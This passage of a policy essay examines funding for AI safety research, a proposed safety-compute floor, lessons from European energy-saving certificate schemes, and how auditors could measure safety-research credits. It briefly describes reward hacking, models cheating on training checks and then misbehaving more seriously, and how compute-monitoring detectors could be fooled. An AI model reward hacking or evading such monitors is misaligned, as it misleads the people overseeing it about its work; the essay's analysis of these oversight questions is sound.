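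The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is somewhat larger. It raised £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans before expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60. It promised another round for the summer of 2026, but according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*, a similar program in 2026 is now unlikely.

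Philanthropists give far more. Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it forecasts more than $1 billion for 2026. The table combines those figures with estimates from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, many of which are best guesses.

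| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351m | over $1bn | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | 2 |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m | 8 |

Adding six smaller funders brings the total to roughly $0.5 billion for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, though some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. Much of it pays for things other than research. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* puts the technical AI safety team's grants at over $150 million in 2025, less than half of what Coefficient Giving committed to the wider field.

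The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is the largest funder with a direct link to a developer. In March it pledged to give away $1 billion within a year (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*), but that sum covers all its causes. Model safety is one of four areas in its work on AI risks, alongside biological threats, cyberattacks and the effects of AI on young people.

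### How much a floor could add

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, by Gan's account, and $9.86 billion in the third, according to Sacra, an investment research firm. At the third-quarter rate, 1 percent of a year's compute and infrastructure costs about $395 million. If Anthropic uses about 4 percent of its compute for safety research, as the earlier rough estimate suggests, it would fall one percentage point short of a 5 percent floor and 21 points short of a 25 percent floor. Paying for all 21 points at cost would take about $8.3 billion a year, more than four times what all the funders in the bulletin expect to give in 2026.

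Anthropic would pay only if paying were cheaper than doing the research, so the fund's income could range from zero to several billion dollars and change quickly. Maryland's payments grew faster than officials could spend them, and the state then diverted much of the money. A fund would also struggle to recruit experienced staff if its income could disappear whenever developers decided to do the research themselves.

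The outside field has absorbed a lot of new money recently. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025, mainly by making larger grants. These included $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organization, and more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy models under control. Coefficient Giving also approved $10 million for a mathematician's new institute 12 days after their first conversation. Compared with these sums, $125 million is manageable. If its grants were as small as the AI Safety Fund's, a shared fund would need to choose about 270 projects, but it could instead give the whole amount to two or three organizations.

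However, turning grants into research takes time and people. Coefficient Giving notes that organizations need time to hire and plan, and says its own staff time is the main limit on what it can achieve. It also sees more promising projects than people to work on them, so a new fund would have to compete for those people.

Suppose 1,000 researchers work outside the companies at a cost of $500,000 each, and the fund adds $125 million a year. If another 250 qualified people are available at that cost, outside research grows by a quarter. If nobody else is qualified, the money raises the existing researchers' pay by a quarter and produces no additional research. The fund might also hire people away from the developers' own safety teams. Coefficient Giving encourages company staff to leave and start new projects, and some may well achieve more outside. But a fund that pays for such a move shouldn't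 count all of their work as additional.

Money may soon become even less scarce. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, puts the next wave of giving at $40 billion a year and reports that it depends on two AI companies going public. If even a tenth of that arrived, developers' payments would add money to a field that already had trouble spending it. Organizations could then refuse grants with inconvenient conditions, which might leave the fund with weaker applicants.

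Delay would also make the fund less useful. In Gan's scenario, concentrating extra safety research at the start of the 18-month dangerous period lowers the probability of catastrophe to 51 percent. Spreading the research evenly over the period, with the same loss of service to customers, lowers it only to about 58 percent. A fund that took a year to collect payments and choose projects would miss the period when research helps most.

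### What cash doesn't buy

A safety researcher at a developer can examine a model during training, look through the training data and ask the engineers why they made a particular choice. A university group with a $1 million grant usually has to work with models that companies have already released. No grant can buy the same access, because only the developer can give it.

*Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a pilot in which four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess the alignment of OpenAI's models and the systems that monitor them. The assessors work in a secure space at the company, under rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers the same access as employees, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according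 to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Huo, 2026).

If the lack of access made outside research half as useful, the fund would have to buy 250 units with its $125 million, at $500,000 each, to break even. Lawmakers could reduce that loss of usefulness by requiring any developer that pays to also give the fund's researchers access. This would cost the developer little money, but it would have to trust more people with its secrets.

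Other research doesn't need inside access. Among the Alignment Project's grantees, economists at Yale and MIT are studying how incentives and information could keep AI systems under control, and two Stanford researchers are working on a training method whose results should be easier to predict. Trout expects this kind of exploratory work to be in short supply, and a company under pressure to release its next model may never start it. A fund would do best to concentrate on such work and leave developers to study their own unreleased models.

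### Chips instead of cash

The Stanford project still needs to test its method at a meaningful scale, and outside researchers rarely have enough chips for that. The Alignment Project offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to DIGIT. At $3 per chip-hour, the full amount would rent about 250 chips for a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a common AI chip. One percent of that would be 17,000 chips, almost 70 times as many as the credits would rent.

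Donated compute also gives researchers the same number of chip-hours when rents rise, whereas a $1 million grant buys about 333,000 chip-hours at $3 each but only half as many at $6. Rents are likely to rise just when developers are racing hardest.

But chips are useless without people to run experiments. If each researcher costs $500,000 a year and can keep 50 chips in use, 17,000 chips would require 340 researchers and $170 million a year in cash. The 100,000 chips that a developer might donate under the AI Futures Project's proposal would require 2,000 researchers. For comparison, Redwood Research's new grant comes to about $35 million a year, enough to rent 1,300 chips if Redwood paid no salaries.

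A sensible payment would combine money and compute. The Alignment Project already does this, and the UK government invited partners to contribute either money or cloud compute when it launched the program. A compulsory version would have to specify the type of chip and when researchers could use it. Otherwise, developers would offer old chips at times when nobody else wanted to use them.

### Where a cash payment falls

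A developer that does more safety research has to take the compute from customers or from capability research. In Gan's model, taking it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, but taking it from capability research delays later ones. Each percentage point of compute taken from capability research delays the end of the 18-month period by 0.11 months, or about three days. By Gan's formula, raising safety research from 5 to 25 percent of compute, using only compute from capability research, would cause a delay of about three months.

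Such a delay gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate before the most dangerous models arrive, but it also exposes people to each earlier dangerous model for longer. Under Gan's main assumptions the benefit is larger, and a given increase in safety research reduces cumulative danger 25 percent more if the compute comes from capability research than from customers. If safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, taking the compute from customers reduces danger more instead.

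| How the developer covers one missing percentage point | Effect on capability research | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|
| Moves chips from capability research to safety | About three days' delay | Later access to better models |
| Moves chips from customers to safety | None | Less service now |
| Donates chips | Depends on which chips it gives up | Depends on which chips it gives up |
| Pays cash | Almost none at first | Almost none at first |

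Gan's model contains no prices and takes the number of chips as given, so the last row needs a separate argument. A developer that pays $395 million keeps all its chips on the same work, and its investors bear the cost. It might respond by buying fewer chips, but Gan notes that Anthropic gets most of its compute through multi-year commitments, so little would change for some time. Even if the developer could immediately cut its compute by 1 percent and spread the cut evenly, capability research would lose only half a percentage point in Gan's scenario, which would delay the end of the period by less than two days.

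A large floor would have a stronger effect over several years. If the payment is $4.50 per missing chip-hour and the floor is 25 percent, a developer that does no safety research pays about $1.13 for every chip-hour it runs, on top of $3 in rent. This works like a 37.5 percent tax on compute and would probably slow the growth of the developer's chip stock. With a 5 percent floor, the equivalent tax is 7.5 percent.

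The fund's own spending wouldn't slow the developers much either. At $3 an hour per chip, all $125 million would rent about 4,800 chips for a year. The fund would probably outbid startups and universities for them rather than the leading developers, who have already secured most of what they need.

Letting developers pay instead of doing safety research gives up a useful delay in capability research only if they would otherwise have taken the compute from capability research. Gan infers from Anthropic's registration statement, which a company files before selling shares to the public, that Anthropic values using chips for research more than the revenue they would earn from customers. A developer with that preference would, if it could choose, take the extra compute for safety from customers, so its capability research would continue at full speed whether it complied or paid.

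The AI Futures Project's version would rule out that choice by reserving 70 percent of compute for customers. A developer already at that minimum could expand safety research only by shrinking capability research, so letting it pay cash instead would remove the delay to capability research. By Gan's 25 percent figure, the fund would need about 156 units to make up for the missing 125, and its break-even price would fall to $800,000. Gan's figure comes from an assumed scenario, but it is a good reason to prefer donated chips to cash in that version, provided the chips are taken from capability research.

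### Who chooses the projects

Developers might push the fund toward research that improves their products or away from work that could embarrass them. The AI Safety Fund began with an independent administrator, the Meridian Institute, but Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over. The Forum is an association of AI companies, and it now manages research into the dangers of its members' models. That may be acceptable for $10 million in voluntary gifts, but it would be a poor arrangement for compulsory payments, because developers would control the money they pay to meet their own obligations.

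Company influence can also stop money from reaching the researchers best placed to use it. METR, which tests what AI models can do and is one of the four organizations in OpenAI's pilot, cannot take money from the OpenAI Foundation, according to the LessWrong post *we need unhobbled donors*. The foundation has put OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba in charge of its grants for model safety. A compulsory fund would have a better claim to independence, since a developer couldn't choose the recipients or withhold money from a critic. METR might still refuse money from a fund with industry representatives on its board.

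Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a similar separation for the organizations that evaluate AI models. Companies would pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors so that no assessor depended on the company it was judging. They cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts and overlooked signs of fraud. An independent nonprofit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund, set minimum qualifications for assessors, rotate them between companies after a fixed period and protect those who reported interference.

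Most of this would suit a research fund too, but rotating the researchers would probably be a mistake. An assessor who stays too long may become friendly with the company, while a researcher may need years to understand how its models work. The fund could instead let researchers stay and rotate the reviewers who decide on their grants.

Koivula and Tlaie's way of raising money would also give the fund a steadier income than alternative compliance payments, which companies make only when they miss the safety floor. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million a year. Five developers would provide $50 million to $250 million a year even if none of them missed the floor. That would be enough to employ reviewers and support a few long projects. Payments for missing research could then go into additional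 grants, and the fund wouldn't have to build a new organization each time.

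## What do Europe's energy-saving certificates show about trading?

Italy and France let companies trade certificates for saved energy, known as white certificates, even though no meter can measure electricity that a household didn't use. Wind farms earn certificates for metered output, but for white certificates both countries have to estimate how much energy people would have used otherwise. Safety credits would pose a similar problem, since nobody can observe the harm that a piece of research prevented.

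### From a new heat pump to a certificate

| | Italy | France |
|---|---|---|
| In operation since | 2005 | 2006 |
| Companies with a target | Distributors of electricity and gas | Sellers of electricity, gas, heat, heating oil and motor fuel |
| Unit | One tonne of oil equivalent | One kilowatt-hour, added up over the life of the measure |
| Ways to comply | Save energy or buy certificates | Save energy, finance approved programs or buy certificates |
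| Cost of falling short | An unspecified penalty until 2018 | €0.02 per missing unit |

France sets each energy seller's target in proportion to its sales. *Les certificats d'économies d'énergie* (2024), a report by the Cour des comptes, the national audit office, describes a typical case. A homeowner pays €9,500 to replace an oil boiler with a heat pump that costs €14,500 before tax. A specialist company reimburses the installer for the €5,000 discount and sells the paperwork to an energy supplier. The supplier sends the paperwork to a government office and receives a certificate for the standard saving from that kind of replacement. It then recovers the cost from all its customers through their energy bills.

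The standard saving covers the equipment's whole life, with later years counting for less. If a measure saves s kilowatt-hours a year for n years, France credits it with

s × (1 + 1/1.04 + 1/1.04² + … + 1/1.04ⁿ⁻¹)

The result is in kWhc, where the c stands for "cumac", short for cumulative and discounted. A measure that saves 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year for 20 years earns about 14,100 kWhc, and one that saves the same amount each year for ten years earns about 8,400. At the average cost of €7.40 per thousand kWhc, the 20-year measure's certificate is worth about €105.

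At the end of each multi-year period, the ministry cancels enough of each company's certificates to cover its target. A company that is short must buy more or pay a penalty, which is nearly three times the average cost of a certificate. Paying was therefore much more expensive than complying in France, whereas in Maryland it had become cheaper. After the periods that ended in 2017 and 2021, the government sent 256 warnings but imposed only three penalties, totaling €27.7 million.

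Italy uses a similar process. A company with a project applies to GSE, the state-owned body that approves certificates, with either a standard value for the saving or its own plan for measuring it. Distributors buy the certificates and, as Di Santo explains, ask GSE to cancel them.

### Who does the work, and how much do companies trade?

Companies with targets received 62 percent of the French certificates issued in 2022 and 2023. Another 35 percent went to specialist firms that had taken over part or all of another company's target. Local authorities, social landlords and the national housing agency received most of the rest. The 62 percent overstates how much the energy sellers do themselves, because nearly all of them rely on intermediaries to find customers and prepare applications.

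Trade in finished certificates is much smaller. The main trading platform, C2E Market, handles barely a tenth of the volume that the government issues. EDF, which has the largest target, does not use it because its lawyers consider certificate purchases to be public procurement, which requires tenders. In Italy, private deals make up about 40 percent of transactions, many of them between related companies at token prices, according to Goldoni's *I fallimenti della regolazione*.

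The French market is thin because its targets are concentrated. At the end of the 2018–2021 period, 129 companies had targets, but five groups accounted for three quarters of the total. A safety credit market with five developers could be even thinner. Developers might trade mostly as French energy sellers do, by paying outsiders to do the work and keeping the credits.

The French scheme costs about €6 billion a year, or €164 per household in 2023. Only about 70 percent of that money reaches the people and companies that save energy. The rest goes to value-added tax, to programs such as training, and to intermediaries.

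### How Italy's certificates reached almost €500

In the early years, Italian certificates were plentiful and cheap. Almost all of them were based on standard values for energy saved, and the value for energy-saving light bulbs was used especially often. Italy also accepted some projects that companies had completed before the market opened.

The government then moved the scheme toward industry. It tightened the use of standard values and, from the end of 2011, gave extra certificates for long-lasting equipment. Industrial projects with a 20-year life typically received 3.36 times as many. Companies submitted 21,708 projects in 2013 and 12,524 in 2016. Rödl & Partner's *Current developments in energy efficiency in Italy* (2016) describes applications that GSE rejected or failed to process within the legal deadline, and the numerous lawsuits that followed.

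In January 2017 a decree raised the national targets, abolished the multiplier and adopted a stricter definition of additional savings. Suppose a factory used 100 units of energy, standard modern equipment would use 85, and the factory's new equipment uses 70. GSE would credit only the 15 units saved relative to standard equipment, not the full 30. The number of new projects fell to 5,695 that year. Certificate prices more than tripled between the end of 2016 and February 2018, when they reached almost €500.

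Distributors had little reason to resist the increase in certificate prices because customers reimbursed them at close to the average market price. The reimbursement rose from €115 per certificate for 2015 to €311 for 2017, and the total cost to customers approached €2 billion a year.

In an early 2017 survey of companies in the market, 36 percent blamed the shortage mainly on overly strict approval of certificates, and 32 percent on unclear rules. Only 12 percent blamed the targets. Many of these companies would have gained from easier approvals, but new projects fell while prices rose, which supports their explanation. Fraud probably contributed indirectly. Italian police were investigating companies that had claimed certificates for work they hadn't done, which gave GSE a reason to check applications more carefully.

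A decree of May 2018 limited the reimbursement to €250. It also let distributors that held at least 30 percent of the certificates for their minimum target buy "virtual" certificates from GSE to cover the rest. Each cost €260 minus the reimbursement, up to €15, so with a €250 reimbursement a virtual certificate cost €10. A real certificate bought for €260 also cost the distributor €10 after reimbursement, so the distributor had no reason to pay more than €260 for one.

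The decree in effect created a price ceiling like those in American electricity markets, but without a fund that could replace much of the missing savings. A virtual certificate represented no saved energy, and €10 would pay for very little of a saving that cost €260. The energy regulator warned that Italy would lose real savings unless distributors later replaced the virtual certificates with real ones.

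The regulator had long opposed a fixed limit on the reimbursement because it feared that traders would treat the limit as a target. Prices did settle around the limit, at about €250 according to Goldoni and around €260 according to the Italian market operator GME (2019). The cap stopped the price increase but did not end the shortage. Although the decree also gave distributors more time to comply and added 30 standard values, GSE still issued about 40 percent fewer certificates in the first nine months of 2018 than a year earlier.

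### How much energy do the French certificates save?

The French government estimates that work supported by the scheme since 2014 saved 106 terawatt-hours in 2020, or 6.5 percent of the country's energy use. The Cour des comptes puts the figure at about 73.5 terawatt-hours and estimates that the standard values overstate savings by at least 30 percent.

The difference is even larger if we start from the number of certificates. Out of every 100 units issued in 2022 and 2023, about 40 came from bonuses and from programs that don't directly save energy. Another 17 came from exaggerated standard values. Based on a 2019 survey of recipients, the Cour des comptes assumes that a fifth of the remaining 43 or so would have been saved without the scheme. That leaves about a third of the original 100.

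Successive governments multiplied the credit for replacing heating systems to encourage people to do it. These bonuses made up 85 percent of the credit for the main type of heat pump in 2022 and 2023. They let the government support a priority without spending its own money, but a seller that met its target with these certificates had saved much less energy than it was credited with.

The standard values were often too high even without a bonus. The Cour des comptes found that the main values for homes were twice as high as estimates from the national renovation observatory. Since their introduction, the government has cut the values for wall insulation by 50 percent, floor insulation by 70 percent and small wood-fired boilers by 80 percent. Trade groups help draft the values and are reluctant to revise them because a revision usually means less credit.

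None of these comparisons measures people's energy use after the work. In a statistical study cited by the Cour des comptes, Peñasco and Anadón followed about 50,000 households in England and Wales and found that the fall in gas use disappeared within one to four years, depending on the type of work. They think the main reason is that people changed their behavior, for example by keeping their homes warmer. If a French household saved 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year for four years and then returned to its old consumption, the true saving would be about 3,800 kWhc, but the work would still be credited with 14,100 kWhc under a standard value based on 20 years.

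That study did not examine French certificates. Warmer homes are also a real benefit, especially for poor households. The Cour des comptes cites another study, which used bank data from 180,000 French households and also found that people adjust their heating after a renovation. By 2024 the government had run the scheme for 18 years without comparing energy use in renovated and unrenovated homes. It was then planning such a comparison, covering a million homes.

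Trading can make the errors worse. Suppose one project costs €60, saves 10 units of energy and earns 10 credits. Another costs €50 and also earns 10 credits, but saves only 5 units. A company that sells certificates will choose the second project because each credit costs €5 instead of €6, even though each unit of energy saved costs €10 instead of €6. Trading leads companies to the cheapest credits, and these are the cheapest energy savings only if the standard values are equally accurate for all types of project.

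### Fraud and bad workmanship

In 2022, government-appointed inspectors found a third of the French projects they visited unsatisfactory. Many of the problems were technical faults or missing documents, not fraud. But 60 percent of the heat pump projects that the government had singled out for inspection failed, and in 11 percent of cases the work hadn't been done.

Inspectors visit few of the projects. The government ordered 12,497 visits in 2023 but received reports on only 6,873, often because inspectors couldn't reach or find the customer. The visits in 2022 covered less than 1 percent of the certificates issued that year.

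Penalties have been small. Since 2015 the government has withdrawn 1.66 percent of certificates and fined companies €17.9 million. It will probably never collect almost €14 million of those fines, because the companies that owed them had sold their certificates and then shut down. A system of safety credits would need sellers that still exist when an auditor finds a problem, or a deposit that the regulator can keep.

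Quality also depends on the customer's interest in the work. In a sample of energy sellers' own inspections, between 9 and 39 percent of household projects failed, compared with at most 0.6 percent of projects for companies, landlords and local authorities. Professional customers understand the work better, and households that pay almost nothing for insulation have less reason to complain. A developer buying safety credits would be more like those households, because it needs only a credit that the regulator accepts and gains little from checking the seller's research unless it can use the results.

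### Why governments kept the schemes

France has responded to the criticism by making the scheme larger. The energy directorate's plan for 2026 to 2030 (DGEC, 2025) sets an annual target of 1,050 billion kWhc, up from an average of 775 billion in the previous period. At the earlier average cost, meeting that target would cost about €7.8 billion a year before tax. The decree (Journal officiel de la République française, 2025) also lowers some of the sales thresholds below which companies are exempt.

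The French government issued certificates for 2,772 billion kWhc between January 2022 and December 2025, according to the Ministère de la Transition écologique (2026). On July 1, 2026, it cancelled certificates to settle companies' targets for those years. Companies that didn't have enough have until December 31 to buy the rest, according to the ministry. A French Sénat report on an anti-fraud bill describes stricter checks, including photo or video evidence for some types of work.

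Other governments also still support certificates. In 2023, Spain added them to a system in which energy suppliers pay into a national fund, so a supplier can now reduce its payment by saving energy. Italy kept its certificate scheme in its draft energy plan after the 2018 crisis. But Goldoni notes that Britain and Denmark had lowered their targets by then.

The schemes reach people whom other programs might miss. In 2022 the French scheme supported more than 1.9 million projects, many of them small. Specialist firms had a reason to look for customers whom an energy seller would not have found. A standard value let these firms offer a discount without first studying the building. Italian officials estimated that certificates saved energy more cheaply than the country's other incentives, although some researchers disagreed.

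Direct subsidies have not clearly worked better. Germany has no certificates and spent €9.6 billion on energy renovation of buildings in 2022, but it achieved only 88 percent of its energy-saving target for 2014 to 2020. Certificates save less than promised, but a fair assessment would compare their savings with what the same money would achieve elsewhere.

### Quick estimates or slow measurement

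France had 226 standard values for energy savings in January 2024, and they accounted for 93 percent of the certificates issued in the previous two years. An official can approve a project that uses one by checking that the work fits the description and reading the saving from a table. The table becomes less accurate as equipment improves and companies learn which values are generous, and revising one value takes one to two years.

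Companies can instead ask for a calculation of their own project's saving, but only about 2 percent of certificates come from this route. The procedure takes about 500 days on average for industrial projects, including discussions before the application. Italian companies waited about a year and a half at best. The Cour des comptes considers the French procedure well suited to industry in theory but unworkable in practice, because companies can't plan around a late and uncertain subsidy.

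The most practical improvement is to keep the standard values but correct them regularly, using measured results from a sample of projects. Earlier French evaluations recommended spending 0.5 to 1 percent of the scheme's funding on evaluation, or €30 million to €60 million a year. That seems cheap when the errors affect billions of euros, but the corrections would apply to future certificates, not to those that companies have already used.

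A regulator of safety research would have less time to correct mistakes. A 500-day approval would take up most of the 18-month dangerous period in Gan's scenario. If the regulator instead used standard values and needed two years to revise them, developers' compute would grow sixteenfold in the meantime.

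## What would one credit of safety research measure?

Safety research has no standard unit. French and Italian officials could misjudge how much energy a project had saved, but everybody agreed on what a kilowatt-hour was. A regulator of safety research would have to count either the money, staff or chips that go into the research, or what the research produces.

| Unit | What the regulator counts | Who could check it | Easiest way to inflate it | Gains from trade |
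|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | Spending on safety research | Financial auditors | Pay more for the same work | Almost none |
| Staff-years | Working time of safety researchers | Auditors with payroll and project records | Rename jobs or hire cheaper people | Some |
| GPU-hours (chip-hours) | Hours that chips spend on safety research | Auditors with access to the company's logs | Relabel other work or run needlessly large experiments | Some, mainly where chips are hard to rent |
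| Published results | Papers, code and data | Anyone can count them, but only experts can judge them | Split one result into several papers | Large on paper |
| Measured improvement | Change in a model's score on a safety test | An outside testing company | Prepare the model for the test | Large if the score reflects real safety |

### Dollars and staff time

If credits measured dollars spent, trading them would save almost nothing, because a dollar costs every developer the same. Outsiders also can't see how much a company spends on safety. Epoch AI divides spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else, with no category for safety, and it can't separate Anthropic's staff costs from the rest. An auditor with access to the accounts could do better, but would have to decide how much of each shared cost belongs to safety research.

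A credit measured in staff-years wouldn't be affected by rising salaries, but people do a shrinking share of the work. In August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). These figures come from ratings made by Claude models, so the exact share is uncertain.

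Neither people nor chips produce research alone. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in AI software is proportional to

L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is labor, by people or AI, and C is research compute. In Gan's scenario, compute grows sixteenfold in two years. If labor stayed the same, research output would grow about 3.5 times. A credit for one staff-year would then represent 3.5 times as much research as before, and a credit for one chip-hour only about 22 percent as much. The exponents describe progress in software, and safety research may depend less on compute. But a regulator that used either unit would have to revise its value often.

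### How auditors would count chip-hours

Anthropic considers compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). The AI Futures Project's most detailed plan for counting compute is verified compute allocation disclosures, which Lifland proposed on November 10, 2026. Larsen and Dean worked out the procedure a week later. They want to use the disclosures to slow capability research, but the same records could support a safety floor.

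The company would first log every job that runs on its chips. Each entry would record the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person responsible. Entries for research jobs would also identify the code, the data and any AI agent that started the job. The company would then convert the chip-hours into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, and estimate how many chips were idle. AI classifiers and staff would sort the jobs into capability research and other work.

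Next, the company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies an outside auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe about 30 research projects that it had not classified as capability research, chosen at random but with larger projects more likely to be picked. The auditor would verify the whole disclosure. Larsen and Dean suggest that companies first include the disclosure in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later move it to financial reports or another channel with real liability.

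In Larsen and Dean's example, 64 percent of compute goes to capability research, 4 percent to other research, and 4 percent to classifiers that detect misuse, while 7 percent sits idle. Another 2 percent serves customers, but Larsen and Dean count it toward capability because the company uses the resulting data for training.

Running misuse classifiers makes a product safer, but it isn't research. If the law counted it as research, the developer in the example could report 8 percent instead of 4 without doing anything new. After Larsen and Dean shift compute away from capability research, classifiers and safety research take 11 percent each. The total of 22 percent is close to the 25 percent floor that the AI Futures Project suggests, but only half of it is research. Anthropic excluded its classifiers when it estimated that safety took 6 percent of its research compute.

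The random sample is a fairly strong check. If a tenth of the compute that a company reports as other research is capability research, the chance that none of it appears among 30 projects is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent. If the mislabeled share is only 2 percent, the chance that none appears in a single report is 55 percent, but a company that kept mislabeling through a year of reports would almost certainly be exposed. This assumes that a reader can recognize capability research from a short description, but a company could make a borderline project sound like safety work.

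Sensors outside the chips could catch some false entries. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the electric current a GPU drew while idling, training a model or answering queries. A detector that had learned only the current patterns of the permitted activities, idling and answering queries, found all 188 episodes of training hidden among queries, usually within seconds. It could fail without warning if the operator secretly trained a model while the detector was learning those patterns. The method can show that a chip is training a model, but not whether the training serves safety or capability.

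### What a 6 percent error would mean

Larsen and Dean think their basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They estimate that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even during a slowdown. Credits would also give companies a reason to cheat, because each extra hour an auditor accepted would be worth money.

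For a developer with one million chips, an error of 6 percent of all compute would be 60,000 chips. That is more than the 50,000 a 5 percent floor requires, so the auditor couldn't tell whether the developer had done any safety research. Under a 25 percent floor, the true share could be as low as 19 percent, and at Anthropic's recent spending, the six-point difference would be worth about $2.4 billion a year. An error of 6 percent of the safety total would be only 3,000 chips under the 5 percent floor.

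Lifland describes two general ways for a company to get around the disclosures, which are misleading auditors about how it divides the compute they can see and using compute outside their view. Larsen and Dean worry most about work on outside compute and about misclassified capability research, because both can happen without an explicit lie.

Hiding chips would help a developer meet a floor but wouldn't help it sell credits. If a developer with one million chips hid 200,000 of them, a 25 percent floor would require it to use 200,000 chips for safety instead of 250,000. But it would earn credits only for the hours it reported, so a seller would gain more by relabeling other work as safety research or by running larger experiments than it needed. In Tadepalli's model, doubling the chips without adding labor raises research output by only 37 percent, but it would double the number of credits.

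Chip-hours also undervalue research that needs few chips. Anthropic says safety research often requires less compute than training a leading model, so its share of compute doesn't show the total effort, 凤凰网 reports. A year of work on a mathematical proof would earn almost no credits, far fewer than a routine experiment repeated on thousands of chips.

Someone would also have to verify the credits. The auditors promised under the White House accord are to examine internal controls, not research. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and to have them monitor measurements such as how it divides its compute. If other developers did the same, a regulator could use those evaluators instead of training its own.

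### Research that serves both aims

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings, began partly as safety research. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used it to teach models goals that are hard to write as a formula. Five years later, OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The method made models better at following instructions and much easier to sell.

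A more recent case is work against reward hacking, which means cheating on a task in a way that passes its checks, such as looking up the answer to a test instead of solving it. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), Anthropic found in August that models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehavior. Preventing reward hacking therefore reduces risk, but it also gives customers an agent that does the work they asked for, which developers want anyway.

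Larsen and Dean would count both as capability research, and Westover and Sheffield also prefer to count too much as capability than too little. That makes sense for a limit on capability research, since companies would try to disguise such research. But under a safety floor, the same rule would deny credit to some of the most useful safety work. A looser rule would let developers sell credits for research that their products need.

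A safety research floor would also have to distinguish safety work from product development. Westover and Sheffield's definition of capability research excludes both narrow safety work and narrow product development. If everything outside that definition counted toward the floor, a developer could meet it by improving the design of its app.

Auditors could give partial credit for mixed work. As an alternative to its publication rule, the AI Futures Project suggests that auditors check whether compute goes to safety research and estimate how much the company would gain from using any capability insights in its own models. The government would adjust the floor accordingly. In its projections, the group assumes that spending 25 percent of compute on safety research speeds up capability as much as spending another 5 percent on capability research. On that basis, a regulator could award 0.8 credits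 for each chip-hour of safety research. But this average would be too high for work on reward hacking and too low for a study that only tests a model for dangerous abilities, so developers would sell credits for the overvalued work.

### Publishing the work instead of classifying it

The AI Futures Project prefers a rule under which auditors would mostly check that the company had published its work. Developers would have to publish the results of everything they ran on compute reserved for safety, along with the code, except where an exemption had been approved in advance, for example because the code would reveal a model's architecture. Researchers could ask auditors to allow further redactions, but the auditors would have to ensure that any progress in capability became public. A company that used this compute for capability research would therefore bear the whole cost and share the benefit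 with its competitors.

Suppose a capability experiment costs $10 million in chip time and is worth $15 million to a developer that keeps the result secret, but only $4 million if competitors can copy it. The developer would never choose to pay for the published version. Under a floor, though, it has to spend the $10 million on published work. If the best safety project is worth $1 million to it, publishing the capability experiment is still the better choice, unless helping its rivals costs it more than the $3 million difference. The rule should therefore work best on developers that care a great deal about their lead.

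Trading would weaken the publication rule further, so the rule suits a floor much better than a market. If developer A sold the credits from that experiment to developer C for $10 million, A would no longer bear the cost, and C could use the result it had paid for. Both would have met their obligations by doing capability research together.

A publication rule might also discourage a developer from using its newest production code and algorithms in safety experiments, because competitors would see them. Researchers would then study older or simpler systems, and their results might not apply to the models people use. The AI Futures Project would allow redactions for this reason, but an auditor would have to decide what can be withheld from the public each time, which brings back some of the judgment the rule was supposed to avoid. The group is unsure how best to balance publication against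 redaction.

A regulator could go further and count publications. Finke tried this in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, using a language model to classify 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind as safety or not, based on their titles. The safety share rose at OpenAI and fell at Anthropic, but the count missed posts on Anthropic's separate alignment website. Developers also rarely publish research that improves their leading models, so the safety share of their published research can differ greatly from the share of all their research.

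Finke thinks the biggest flaw is treating every publication as equal. If each one earned a credit, a developer could divide a large study into five short papers and earn five. Fixed values for different types of study would have the same weakness as France's standard values for energy savings, and the types that earned the most credit for the least work would soon dominate.

### Paying for better test scores

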